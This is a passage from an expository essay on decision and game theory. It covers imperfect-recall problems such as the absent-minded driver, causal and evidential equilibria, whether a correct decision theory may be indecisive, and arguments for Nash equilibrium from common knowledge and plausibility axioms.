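4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The driver's expected payoff has a slope of 4 − 6*p*, so it peaks at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Setting *p* = 2/3 is the *ex ante optimal* plan, the one with the highest expected utility judged before the problem begins. Randomising gives the driver a higher expected payoff than any fixed act, which cannot happen in a single-agent problem where the agent forgets nothing.

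Whether the driver should still drive on with probability 2/3 when he reaches an exit depends on how likely he thinks it is that this is the first exit, and on whether he expects a change of mind here to occur at the other exit too. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares two rules for assigning the probability of being at each exit. *Generalised thirding* weights each exit by how often the plan leads there. On the optimal plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. *Generalised double halving* keeps each complete route's original probability and divides it equally among the exits on that route. The probability that he is at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

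The names "thirder" and "halver" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and halvers hold that she should give it 1/2.

A causal driver assumes that he will follow his original plan at the other exit. If this is the first exit, driving on is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and exiting is worth 0. If it is the second, driving on is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. With the thirding probabilities, the expected value of driving on is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 and that of exiting is 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With the halving probabilities, driving on is worth 5/3 and exiting is worth 4/3, so he would abandon the plan and drive on.

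An evidential driver assumes that any new probability *q* of driving on would apply at both exits. If he also uses double halving, each plan has the same value as at the start, 4q − 3q², so he keeps to 2/3. Thirding counts a route twice if it passes two exits, so the value becomes 2(4q − 3q²)/(1 + q), which peaks when *q* is about 0.53. He would therefore revise his plan on reaching an exit, although he was certain to reach one and learned nothing new about the road by doing so. An agent that uses a causal or evidential rule for acts will thus keep to the best plan only if it also uses a suitable rule for judging where it is.

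### Several stable plans

Causal reasoning with thirding leads back to the ex ante optimum in the driver's problem, but it does not always do so. Suppose an agent chooses between *a* and *b* on each of two visits it cannot tell apart. It receives 2 if it chooses *a* both times, 1 if it chooses *b* both times, and 0 if its choices differ. These are the payoffs from the park game, with the agent's two visits in place of the two friends.

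If the agent chooses *a* with probability *x* on each visit, the plan is worth

2x² + (1 − x)² = 3x² − 2x + 1.

The best plan, judged in advance, is "always *a*", which is worth 2. But suppose the agent has adopted "always *b*", which is worth 1. If it switched to *a* on this visit alone, its two choices would differ and it would get 0. This is true whichever visit it thinks it is on, because both visits are certain to happen and the payoffs are symmetric. An agent that considers only what this one choice causes will therefore stay with "always *b*". An agent that takes a switch now to mean a switch on both visits will abandon it, because that would raise its payoff from 1 to 2.

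Under causal decision theory, an agent that plans to choose *a* with probability 1/3 has nothing to gain by deviating, as in the mixed equilibrium of the park game. Yet this is the worst plan available, worth only 2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues define two kinds of stable plan. In a *causal equilibrium*, the agent uses thirding and cannot gain by changing its act on one visit while keeping to its plan everywhere else. In an *evidential equilibrium*, the agent uses double halving and cannot gain by changing its behaviour on all the visits it cannot tell apart. They prove that every ex ante optimal plan is an evidential equilibrium and that every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. The two-visit problem shows that a causal equilibrium need not be evidential.

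Evidential equilibria need not be ex ante optimal either. Suppose the agent visits a red room and a blue room and can tell them apart, but in the second room it has forgotten what it did in the first. On Tewolde and colleagues' definition, changing its choice in one room leaves the plan for the other unchanged. "Always *b*" is now an evidential equilibrium too, since a change in either room alone produces a mismatch. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide whenever the agent never faces two situations it cannot tell apart in one course of events. An evidential theorist could treat a choice in the red room as evidence about the choice in the blue room, but this would be another decision about how to extend the theory.

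Finding a good plan is also computationally hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a huge range of problems that have none so far. The problem can be NP-hard even when there is only one kind of situation, and even good approximations cannot be found efficiently unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The same limit on approximation applies to finding evidential equilibria.

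Causal equilibria are probably easier to find. They are the plans that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that no small allowed change to the plan's probabilities increases expected utility to first order. For many problems, including the driver's, finding an approximate causal equilibrium belongs to a class called CLS, which covers searches that improve a solution by small steps. The problem is among the hardest in that class, but it cannot be NP-hard unless another widely held conjecture fails. Deciding whether some causal equilibrium reaches a given expected utility, however, is NP-hard.

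The easier search may find a poor plan. In the two-visit problem with indistinguishable visits, the slope of the plan's value is 6*x* − 2. An agent that improves its plan in small steps will reach "always *a*" if it starts with *x* above 1/3 and "always *b*" if it starts below. Many reinforcement learning methods also improve behaviour in small steps. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the relative ease of finding causal equilibria is a reason to use them for some purposes. That ease could well justify the easier search for an agent with limited computing power, but it is no reason to think that "always *b*" is as rational as "always *a*".

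### Whether act theories and plan theories compete

A theorist could avoid these problems by ranking plans from the start and telling the agent to carry out the best one. This settles the two-visit problem in favour of "always *a*", but it does not make every theory definite. The predictor coordination problem involves only one choice, so A and B are already complete plans, and both are ratifiable.

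Some philosophers think act theories and plan theories answer different questions. An act theory identifies the best act given what the agent knows now, and a plan theory identifies the best plan given what the agent knew at the start. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, taking both is the better act, but the better plan is to leave the $1,000. On this view, the two verdicts are consistent because they are based on different information.

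Defenders of plan theories reply that a decision problem tests a whole procedure for choosing. The procedure may have to respond at several points, including inside a predictor's model of what the agent would do on seeing a full box. To find which procedure does best on average, we have to count each procedure's effects at all these points. Defenders add that an agent's choices at different times should serve a common purpose, and that advice which is good for each choice in isolation sets those choices against each other if it leads the agent to undo its own plans.

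A ranking of acts and a ranking of plans can both be correct, but they conflict when an agent uses them to decide what to do. An agent looking at two full boxes must either take the $1,000 or leave it, and knowing that the rankings answer different questions doesn't help it choose. An act theorist can agree that the agent should have committed beforehand to leaving the $1,000 and still tell it to take the money now. To reject this advice, a plan theorist has to argue that the agent should still act from its earlier point of view. Average performance supports that conclusion only if one already accepts that the rational act is the one the best procedure would produce.

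An agent can apply an act theory using only its present beliefs and, if the theory is causal, its view of what causes what, but to apply a plan theory it needs the probabilities it started from, before it made any observations. Puzzles include these probabilities, but outside them it is unclear how far back the agent should go, or which facts, including mathematical facts, it should treat as still unknown. Two agents with the same beliefs today may have started from different probabilities, so the same plan theory can require them to act differently.

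## Whether the correct theory should be indecisive

In the predictor coordination problem, both A and B are ratifiable, and comparing plans instead of acts does not settle the choice between them. A causal theorist can look for a rule that selects one of them, or accept that the correct theory permits both. Weatherson, in *Indecisive Decision Theory*, argues for permitting both. On his view, a correct theory sometimes neither ranks one option as best nor ranks the options as tied.

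His main examples involve a predictor and resemble the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters decide separately what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 7, going after the stag yields 10 if the other hunter does the same and nothing otherwise, while going after a hare yields 7 either way. The predictor coordination problem has the same payoffs, with the predictor's forecast in place of the other hunter's choice.

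These problems have two ratifiable options, and Weatherson argues in the abstract of a talk that both are permissible. His reason is that no theory can systematically select one without violating some basic principles of dynamic coherence, which concern how an agent's choices at different times fit together. He does not name the principles there, so testing the argument requires finding a plausible one and checking whether the rules that select an option violate it.

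### Rules that select an option

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) sorts causal theories by what they recommend in problems like this one. They all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they differ when two options are ratifiable. In the predictor coordination problem, their recommendations depend on what A and B are worth given each choice.

Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare what each option is worth if the agent chooses it. A is worth 9 and B is worth 7, so they select A, as an evidential theorist would. Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett in effect compare how much better each option is than the other if the agent chooses it. A is better by 9 − 7 = 2 and B by 7 − 1 = 6, so they select B. These four theories differ in other ways. For example, Podgorski compares options in pairs, as in a tournament, and Barnett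 treats ratifiability as a matter of degree.

Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either option. For James Joyce, the verdict depends on how likely the agent thinks each choice is when it starts to deliberate. Hare and Hedden, in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the name "Decision Dependence" for the more general claim that what an agent ought to do can depend on what it believes it will do. The predictor coordination problem is self-reinforcing, because choosing either option gives the agent reason to think that option is better. Advice to favour self-reinforcing options would therefore not help, since it applies equally to A and B.

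The case for selecting A is that an agent who chooses it can expect more. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) gives an older argument for adding some rule of this sort. It concludes that maximising expected utility sometimes recommends an option that is not a rational choice, so other principles have to supplement it.

The case for selecting B is less obvious. It rests on a distinction in Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) between two kinds of good news that an act can bring. An act can be evidence that the world is good in ways the agent cannot control, or evidence that the act itself is making the world better. Gallow thinks that only the second kind counts in the act's favour. On this view the agent should select B, because choosing B is evidence of having made a bigger difference, even though choosing A is evidence of a higher payoff.

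Gallow accepts uncomfortable consequences of this rule. In a comment on a post by Schwarz, he considers someone who can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has almost certainly foreseen the choice. If Dionysos foresaw Aleppo or Damascus, he is waiting in that city with an unpleasant orgy, which has utility −1. If he foresaw Homs, he is about to poison the other two cities, so going to either would have utility −30, while torture in Homs has utility −20. On Gallow's rule the traveller should go to Homs, because that makes things 10 units better than going to either other city would. Going to Aleppo makes things only 9 units better than going to Homs, which would have had utility −10. If going to a poisoned city had utility −25 instead, Homs would have an advantage of only 5, and Gallow would send the traveller to Aleppo or Damascus.

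Schwarz is unsure what to say about the case, but he suggests a rule that would avoid Homs in both versions. The rule treats "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single coarse option, which is ratifiable even though neither city is ratifiable alone. The agent finds the best ratifiable option, coarse or fine, and then chooses among the options within it. In the predictor coordination problem, this rule would select A, assuming that "best" means worth the most if the agent chooses it.

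### A possibility that should make no difference

A natural candidate for a coherence principle comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Gallow gives an example in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. Suppose someone offers a bet that the world will end tonight. If it ends, no money will change hands, so a person deciding whether to bet can ignore that possibility. Gallow's *Weak Sure Thing Principle* generalises this reasoning. Suppose the agent's choice does not causally affect whether *E* is true, and options A and B lead to the same outcome whenever *E* is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that *E* is true.

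Both rules for selecting an option violate this principle. Suppose that an organiser, who foresees the agent's choice perfectly, may have cancelled the game, in which case A and B both pay nothing. In one version, she cancelled it with probability 1/2 if she foresaw A and never if she foresaw B. In another, she cancelled it with probability 3/4 if she foresaw B and never if she foresaw A. The agent cannot affect what she has done, and its choice matters only if the game is on. The expected values change, however, and the table shows them along with what each rule selects.

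| | No cancellation | Possible cancellation if she foresaw A | Possible cancellation if she foresaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values if the agent chooses A | A 9, B 7 | A 4.5, B 3.5 | A 9, B 7 |
| Values if the agent chooses B | A 1, B 7 | A 1, B 7 | A 0.25, B 1.75 |
| Worth most if the agent chooses it | A | B | A |
| Larger margin | B | B | A |
| Ratifiable | both | both | both |

One rule selects the option that is worth most if the agent chooses it. This rule switches from A to B in the middle column. The rule that compares margins switches from B to A in the last column, because B's margin falls from 6 to 1.5 while A's remains 2. If the game is on, both versions are identical to the original problem, so the principle requires the same verdict as in the original.

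The violation also shows up over time, when the agent plans while the game may be off and then learns, before acting, that it is on. In the middle column, an agent that looks for the option that is worth most if chosen will plan to choose B, then switch to A after the news. The news only rules out a possibility in which its choice made no difference, and the agent could have allowed for it when planning. The same rule also required an agent to abandon its plan in the two-button problem, where no news arrived.

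A defender of the margin rule could reply that the possible cancellation is relevant, because choosing B makes less difference on average if it often goes with a cancelled game. But this reply concerns how much good the agent should expect its choice to do. It gives the agent no reason to prefer A in the only cases where its choice matters.

The problem extends beyond these two rules. Suppose we modify the original problem so that both options yield −7 with probability 1/2 if the agent chooses A, and both yield −0.2 with probability 5/6 if it chooses B. Neither possibility depends causally on the choice. If the agent chooses A, A is now worth 1/2 × 9 − 1/2 × 7 = 1, and B would have been worth 1/2 × 7 − 1/2 × 7 = 0. If it chooses B, B is worth 1/6 × 7 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 1, and A would have been worth 1/6 × 1 − 5/6 × 0.2 = 0. The two options now differ only in their labels, so a rule that relies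 on these expected values alone cannot select either. By the Weak Sure Thing Principle, it cannot select either in the original problem.

The theory cannot call A and B tied either, because a small improvement to one would break a tie. If B's payoff rises to 7.1, adding possibilities of the same sort again reduces the problem to one in which each option is worth 1 if the agent chooses it and 0 otherwise, so the rule must still treat A and B alike. Weatherson also concludes that neither option is best and the two are not tied, though his argument may differ. Gallow proves the general result about adding such possibilities, generalising an argument he credits to an unpublished manuscript by Weatherson.

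### What stable verdicts cost

Orthodox causal theory avoids this result and satisfies the principle by taking account of what the agent expects to do. When choosing A goes with a 1/2 chance of cancellation, the theory requires A only if the agent is more than 6/7 sure of choosing it, up from 3/4 in the original problem. But learning that the game is on is evidence against the agent's choosing A, and an agent that was 6/7 sure will become exactly 3/4 sure. The news therefore does not change the agent's verdict.

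The drawback is that the verdict still changes as the agent makes up its mind. If an agent chose B after the theory had forbidden it, the agent would learn that it was choosing B, and B would then be the rational choice under the theory. Gallow finds it unnatural for a prohibition to end as soon as someone violates it, or for a permission to end as soon as someone uses it. Many philosophers have looked for alternatives for this reason.

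Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it ranks all the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each choice. Evidential theory is stable, and so are the rules that compare A and B by their expected values. He proves that no stable theory can satisfy the full *Sure Thing Principle* together with two modest assumptions. The full principle covers cases in which A and B are equally rational on the supposition that *E* is false, even if their outcomes differ. One assumption is that an option is irrational if it always falls short of some amount that every alternative always exceeds. The other is that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a known amount, so a 50% chance of $100 counts the same as $50.

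His example of a self-frustrating decision helps explain the proof. A time traveller wants to save the library of Alexandria by stopping one of two generals. One has orders to start the fire, but she does not know which. She knows from history books that the library burned, so whichever general she stops, the other had the orders. The generals are otherwise alike, and a stable theory must rank the two acts equally.

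Suppose there is a 10% chance, whatever she does, that the books are wrong and the left general had the orders. Stopping the left general is better if the books are wrong and equally rational if they are right, so by the Sure Thing Principle it is better overall. If she stops the left general, she has a 0.1 chance of success, while stopping the right one would have had a 0.9 chance. If she stops the right general, stopping the left one would certainly have succeeded.

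The same expected values can arise without any reason to favour the left general. Suppose the books are reliable again and saving the library has a value of 1. Suppose also that, if she stops the left general, there is a 20% chance that she is in a situation where the outcome is worth 0.5 whichever general she stops. The Sure Thing Principle implies that adding this possibility makes no difference, so the two acts are still equally rational. Yet the expected values of stopping the left and right generals are now 0.1 and 0.9 if she stops the left one, and 1 and 0 if she stops the right one. These are the same values as with the unreliable books, so a stable theory would have to rank the two acts equally and also rank one above the other.

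An indecisive theorist can reject one of this proof's assumptions. Gallow assumes that a stable theory ranks every pair of options, so that two options are equally rational if neither ranks higher. Weatherson denies that two permitted options must be equally good, and someone who agrees with him need not let a small advantage elsewhere decide between them. Gallow suggests that people who believe in incomparable options can read "at least as rational as" as "not less rational than", but this new relation may not be transitive, and then it isn't a ranking. Suppose B+ is slightly better than B, and A is incomparable with both. Then B is not less rational than A, and A is not less rational than B+, but B is less rational than B+.

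Conflict with the Weak Sure Thing Principle is harder to avoid. A theory that permits every ratifiable option satisfies the principle in the predictor coordination problem, because a possible cancellation shrinks the values of A and B in the same proportion and so never changes which is larger. But Gallow derives another conflict with three options. His proof needs the assumption that an agent may ignore an option that is certain to do worse than all the others.

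Imagine three boxes in a circle, one of which contains a prize. Whichever box the agent picks, the prize is in that box with probability 2/6, in the next box with probability 3/6, and in the remaining box with probability 1/6. The boxes are symmetric, so a stable theory must rank all three equally. But if the prize is in the third box, the first two are both empty, so by the weak principle the agent can compare them on the supposition that the prize is not in the third. On that supposition, the second box has a 3/5 chance of holding the prize if the agent picks the first, and a 2/3 chance if it picks the second, so the second is better than the first either way. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second and the first is better than the third. A theory that permits all three boxes handles this case no better than one designed to select among them.

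Orthodox causal theory avoids the circle by recommending whichever box the agent thinks is most likely to contain the prize, given what it expects to do. But the theory's recommendation can depend on whether an option that nobody should take is available. In Gallow's example, one door always pays $100 and a second always loses $100. A third door pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take the losing door, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is nearly certain it will take the losing door, the theory recommends the third door. Without the losing door, the theory would recommend the door that always pays $100.

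So the proofs force every side to give something up, and they do not show that indecision never has drawbacks. Weatherson's case looks strongest for problems with two ratifiable options, where the selecting rules respond to a cancellation that should not matter. Indecision needs a separate defence in problems with no ratifiable option.

### Whether permission is guidance

People consult a decision theory to find out what to do, so an indecisive theory seems not to help an agent that already knew it could choose A or B, as in the predictor coordination problem. One reply is that permission is a form of guidance. The theory would rule out a third option that always yielded nothing. Even with only A and B available, it implies that neither choice would be a mistake and that the agent can stop looking for a decisive reason.

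This reply works better for a theory that definitely permits both options than for one that leaves their status indeterminate. In *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, Bales asks whether an agent may choose an option when it is indeterminate whether the option is permissible. He offers a counterexample to two existing answers and proposes two others. So a theorist who says it is indeterminate whether the man in Damascus may leave for Aleppo must also explain what the man should do with that information.

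A theory can definitely permit each of two options without permitting the agent to pick between them in any way it likes. When someone offers an agent two identical ten-dollar notes, any method of picking will do, but in the predictor coordination problem the method matters. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and the predictor, unable to foresee the toss, is equally likely to have forecast either option. A is then worth 5 and B is worth 7, so the toss is worth 6 on average, which is less than the agent could expect from settling on either option.

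Schwarz wants decision theory to do more than identify permissible options. He wants it to provide "an instruction for building an ideal agent" that connects the agent's beliefs and desires to its behaviour in as many cases as possible. He objects to theories that give no verdict when no option is ratifiable, but a theory that permits both A and B does give a verdict. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz also accepts that some gaps may be unavoidable, since every existing version of decision theory fails to give a verdict on some problems, such as those in which expected utility is undefined.

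The permissive theory does not fully specify how to build an agent, since an agent that always settles on A and an agent that always settles on B both satisfy it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay on agents with gaps in their preferences, points out that an agent that may follow any of several plans will look afterwards as if it strictly preferred the one it took, although that plan was never mandatory. A reader of the essay responds that, for questions such as whether an AI system can be shut down, he doesn't think he cares about the difference between a mandatory option and one the agent actually chooses. The difference matters a good deal for judging whether the agent was rational. But predicting what the agent will do also requires knowing how it picks among the permitted plans, which the theory does not specify.

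## What follows when every player knows the same theory of rational play

If a theory permits both A and B, an agent acting alone can pick either. In a game, another player has to predict the pick, which makes it appealing to require a definite theory, one that recommends a single strategy to each player. Game theorists have long argued that if a definite theory is correct and every player knows it, its recommendations must form an equilibrium.

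### The indirect argument for equilibrium

The argument goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) founded modern game theory. Nash gave a version of it in his doctoral thesis. It is indirect because it assumes that a correct theory of rational play exists and asks what such a theory could recommend. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, presents a version for two players, which depends on four premises:

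1. The theory is definite, so it recommends exactly one strategy, pure or mixed, to each player.
2. Both players follow the theory. This and the structure of the game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.
3. Each player can work out whatever follows from their common knowledge.
4. A rational player chooses a best reply to the strategy she expects the other player to use.

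Suppose the theory recommends strategy *s* to Ann and strategy *t* to Bob. By the first three premises, Ann can work out that Bob will use *t*. By the fourth, she chooses a best reply to *t*. She also follows the theory, so *s* must be a best reply to *t*. The same reasoning shows that *t* is a best reply to *s*, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If the theory recommended a pair that was not an equilibrium, at least one player who knew the theory would have a reason to depart from it.

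Ann uses the uniqueness premise when she infers Bob's strategy from the fact that he follows the theory. If the theory permits him two strategies, she knows only that he will use one of them, and she cannot find her best reply until she assigns each a probability.

The fourth premise is also open to dispute, because the idea of a best reply is causal. Psychological twins who both follow functional decision theory cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither sees a reason to depart from the theory, because each expects that if she departed, the other would too. The argument therefore establishes equilibrium only for players who reason causally about each other.

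If a game has a unique rational solution for those players, that solution is an equilibrium, but a game with only one equilibrium can still lack a unique rational solution. Sugden illustrates this with a variant of Matching Pennies, in which Ann wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob plays heads | Bob plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
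| **Ann plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, each player plays heads with probability 1/3. But if Ann expects this of Bob, heads, tails and every mixture of them are worth 2/3 to her. No belief about Bob could make the 1/3 mixture her uniquely best choice. Yet how she breaks this tie matters to Bob, who should play tails if Ann is more than 1/3 likely to play heads.

Robert Aumann suggested in 1987 that the 1/3 describes Bob's belief about what Ann will do, rather than anything Ann does. To show that rational players must have such beliefs, he assumed that they start from the same probabilities and later differ only because they have different information. Sugden replies that two people with the same information may reasonably draw different conclusions if the evidence does not settle the matter. Aumann's assumption makes sense only if every body of information supports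 exactly one set of rational beliefs. Sugden considers that claim as much an act of faith as the assumption that every game has a unique solution.

### What remains without uniqueness

Suppose the players still have common knowledge of the game and of each other's rationality, but no theory singles out a strategy for them. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed independently in 1984 that the players can then rule out only strategies that are not rationalizable. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, where that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on without end. In a two-player game, the rationalizable strategies are those that remain after repeatedly deleting every strictly dominated one. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy,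 pure or mixed, does better whatever the opponent does.

Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen work through the following example in *Philosophy of Game Theory*. One player chooses the row and receives the first payoff, and the other chooses the column.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Middle** | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 4 |

The row player never chooses Top, because Middle gives her a higher payoff in every column. The column player would choose Centre if he expected Top. If he knows her payoffs and knows she is rational, he discards Centre, since Left gives him more against both Middle and Bottom. If she knows that he knows this, she discards Bottom, because Middle gives her more in both remaining columns. If he knows that she knows this, he chooses Left. Each step requires one more layer of knowledge, and a small doubt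 at any layer can stop the process. With enough layers, though, only Middle and Left remain, and they form an equilibrium.

The predictor coordination problem becomes a game if a second player takes the predictor's place:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **B** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

Neither strategy can be eliminated in this game. A is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is more than 70% likely to choose A, and B is the best reply if the player thinks that probability is below 70%. Ann can justify A if she expects Bob to choose A, thinks he expects her to choose A, and so on. Bob can justify B with the same kind of reasoning. If Ann chooses A and Bob chooses B, Ann gets nothing and Bob gets 7. Both strategies are rationalizable, but this pair is not an equilibrium.

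Bicchieri (2009), in *Rationality and Indeterminacy*, describes a sale that can fail even when the players have common knowledge of rationality. A seller may ask $1 or $2 for something worth $3 to the buyer, whose strategy specifies which prices she would accept. Common knowledge of rationality rules out only the strategy of refusing both prices. The seller may therefore ask $2, expecting the buyer to accept either price, while she plans to accept only $1, expecting him to ask for that. Each player's beliefs are internally consistent, but each is wrong about what the other will do. In Bicchieri's view, rationality alone guarantees only internal consistency, so it does not support what she calls the "central dogma of game theory", that rational players with common knowledge always play an equilibrium. Also requiring the buyer's strategy to be rational at each price would prevent this failure,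 but the players would need to know that they share the requirement.

Sugden's deeper objection, which draws on work by Ken Binmore, is that Bernheim and Pearce let each player hold any belief that a suitable chain of beliefs supports but do not explain how she arrives at one belief rather than another. To predict Bob, Ann has to predict his beliefs about her, which depend on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. Sugden contrasts this with forecasting rain in Norwich ten days ahead. Meteorologists may disagree about the probability, but each can appeal to climate records and a theory of weather. Ann has no comparable evidence about a perfectly rational opponent if she knows only the game and that both players are rational.

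The same regress arises in games that look trivial. Suppose two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key. Each wins £10 if both press red, £100 if both press white, and nothing otherwise. White is the better choice only for someone who thinks the other person is likely enough to press it, and common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply that. A prior agreement to press white wouldn't settle the matter either if the players keep agreements only when doing so maximises expected utility.

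Sugden concludes that common knowledge of rationality is incoherent in games like Matching Pennies, because it requires players to have probabilities they have no way to form. This conclusion may be too strong, since Ann could bring a belief about Bob into the game from habit or past experience, and the definition of rationality would not forbid it. But the regress does show that her belief must come from somewhere other than the theory of rational play.

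### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

In 1995 Aumann and Adam Brandenburger identified conditions under which the players' beliefs do form an equilibrium. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the other players' actions her conjecture. According to the summary in Brandl and Brandt's *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026), two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might choose *t*. She knows that he is rational and what he expects of her, so *t* must be a best reply to his conjecture. Likewise, any action Bob thinks Ann might choose must be a best reply to hers. Neither needs to know that the other has this knowledge.

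With three or more players, these conditions are not enough. Two players may disagree about a third, or one may think the others' choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's result for such games therefore also requires the players to have a common prior and common knowledge of their conjectures.

In the two-player version of the predictor coordination problem, the conditions rule out the case in which Ann confidently expects Bob to choose A while he confidently expects her to choose B. They allow both players to expect A, or both to expect B. They also assume knowledge that is hard to get. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen point out that, for an equilibrium in pure strategies, this is knowledge of what the other player will choose. A player usually consults a theory of games because she does not know this.

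Perhaps Ann could work out what Bob will do by imagining herself in his position. Jacobsen showed in 1996 that if a player reasons rationally in both positions and assumes that her opponent is like her, her strategy and her conjecture about his form an equilibrium. But two players who do this separately may settle on different equilibria. Isaac Levi also objected that nobody can predict a choice while deliberating about it, and this method requires Ann to predict her own choice from Bob's position.

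### An argument from shared judgements of plausibility

Brandl and Brandt derive equilibrium play without assuming that either player knows the other's conjecture, or even that the other is rational. They consider a two-player game together with all the smaller games that result from deleting some of its actions. A solution concept, in their sense, labels some of each player's actions as plausible in each of these games. They impose two axioms:

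- *Rationality*: all of a player's plausible actions are best replies to one and the same belief about the opponent.
- *Inheritance*: if we delete only actions that are not plausible, every plausible action is still plausible in the smaller game.

Rationalizability allows a different belief to support each action. If we weaken the rationality axiom in the same way and keep inheritance, the plausible actions under the most permissive solution concept are exactly the rationalizable ones. Requiring a single belief gives a much stronger result. For almost all two-player games, Brandl and Brandt prove that a solution concept with inheritance satisfies rationality if and only if, in the game and in each smaller game, the plausible actions are those with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium.

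For the core of the proof, suppose we delete all of Bob's implausible actions. By inheritance, Ann's plausible actions remain plausible, so by rationality they are all best replies to one belief. That belief can only concern Bob's plausible actions, since he has no others left. If we instead delete Ann's implausible actions, we get a belief about her plausible actions to which all of Bob's plausible actions are best replies. If we read the two beliefs as mixed strategies, each is a best reply to the other.

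Almost every two-player zero-sum game has a single equilibrium, as do its smaller games. In those games, exactly one solution concept satisfies the axioms. It identifies which actions are plausible but not how often to play them. In Sugden's version of Matching Pennies, the axioms also yield a single answer, that both heads and tails are plausible. Ann therefore doesn't have to randomise for no reason, but she gets no more guidance than she did from rationalizability.

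When a game has several equilibria, the axioms leave the choice among them open. Brandl and Brandt's example has the same payoffs as the park game, in which two separated friends each choose a gate. Under one acceptable solution concept only north is plausible, under another only south is, and under a third both are. Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among these concepts as a matter of convention. The two-player version of the predictor coordination problem likewise has three acceptable answers: A, B, or both.

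A solution concept that satisfies the axioms may also fail to exist, even when the game itself has only one equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt give this example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row 4** | 4, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

Repeated elimination leaves only row 1 and column 1 if we delete row 4, or only row 2 and column 2 if we delete row 3 instead. If we delete both rows, then by inheritance rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2 must all be plausible in what remains. But columns 1 and 2 are equally good for the column player only if he gives row 1 a probability of 2/5. Each is then worth 6/5 to him, while column 3 is worth 7/5, so no single belief makes both columns 1 and 2 best replies, and the axioms conflict.

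Inheritance is also a stronger assumption than it looks. A single solution concept labels both players' actions, so the players have to agree about what is plausible, both in the game they face and in many games they do not. Brandl and Brandt state that the players mutually understand that these judgements persist. Their result does not require either player to know that the other is rational, but it does require a shared standard, and that standard does not determine which gate two friends should choose.

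### Players who can see through each other

In all these arguments, each player holds the other's choice fixed when she considers changing her own. When players move in turn, this assumption can lead to results that are bad for everyone. Sugden discusses a short version of the Centipede game, in which Ann and Bob take turns deciding whether to stop.

| How the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
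| Ann stops at once | 0 | 0 |
| Ann continues and Bob stops | −1 | 10 |
| Both continue and Ann stops on her second turn | 9 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 19 |

Backward induction starts from the last choice and works back to the first. On her second turn, Ann would stop, because stopping gives her 9 rather than 8. Bob foresees this and would stop before her, because that gives him 10 rather than 9. Ann foresees that too, so she stops at once and both get nothing.

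Sugden objects that Ann can't compare stopping with continuing unless she knows what Bob would do if she continued. If rational players always stop at once, Bob might conclude that she is irrational if she continued. If he then thought she was more than 10% likely to continue on her second turn, he would do better to continue himself, and she would do better to continue on her first turn. To prove that she must stop, a theorist has to make an assumption about how rational players interpret irrational moves that is not part of the definition of rationality.

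Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that earlier moves are fixed. They suppose that every player correctly foresees the outcome, and that if a player had chosen differently, everyone would have foreseen that choice instead. The solution must then be an outcome that the players would still bring about after foreseeing it.

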